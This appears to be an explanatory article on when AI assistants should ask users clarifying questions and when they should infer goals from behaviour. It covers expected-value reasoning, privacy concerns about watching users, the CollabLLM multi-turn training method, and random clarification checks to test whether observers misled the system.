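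Asking is more useful if the assistant can reuse the answer. If a user has the same goal on ten occasions and answers correctly, asking once gives a total value of 9.5, while guessing B each time gives a total of 4 on average. If her goal changes from day to day, an old answer may be no better than a guess.

Molinaro and colleagues recommend asking for clarification particularly when plausible interpretations of a request would lead to very different actions. If a user asks for a summary of a report, an assistant can often start with a sensible format and adjust it later. If she asks it to "clear out the old files", it should ask which ones before deleting anything. They also point out that documents, meetings and messages record the past, whereas a goal concerns the future. A system that can explain everything a person did last month may still fail to predict what she wants to do next.

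Silent inference saves effort, and it can suggest goals a user would never have listed. But it requires the assistant to watch her, and in a workplace an employer could use the same records to monitor her. Molinaro and colleagues argue that a goal inferred from behaviour shouldn't automatically have the same status as one its owner has endorsed. They also cite a 2026 study by Vivienne Chi and colleagues in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals, even when the latter were equally relevant and better formulated. So even an accurately inferred goal may be less useful to someone who had no part in choosing it.

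How developers train an assistant can affect how often it asks clarifying questions. A rater who compares single replies may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to better help later. Molinaro and colleagues describe a method called CollabLLM, which estimates rewards over simulated multi-turn conversations. This encourages models to clarify unclear requests before answering.

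Asking also lets a system discover that observers have misled it. The system that gives A a probability of 0.8 never asks, so it may go on helping with A while 7 in 10 users want B. Some users will undo the unwanted help, but others will put up with it or stop using the assistant. Developers could make the system ask one user in twenty at random, even when it is confident. If 8 in 10 users really do want A, each question loses 0.1 compared with helping straight away, an average of only 0.005 per user. After 400 users, the system would have about 20 answers. If the observers were right, about 16 of those would be A, so getting only 6 would be a good reason to stop trusting them.
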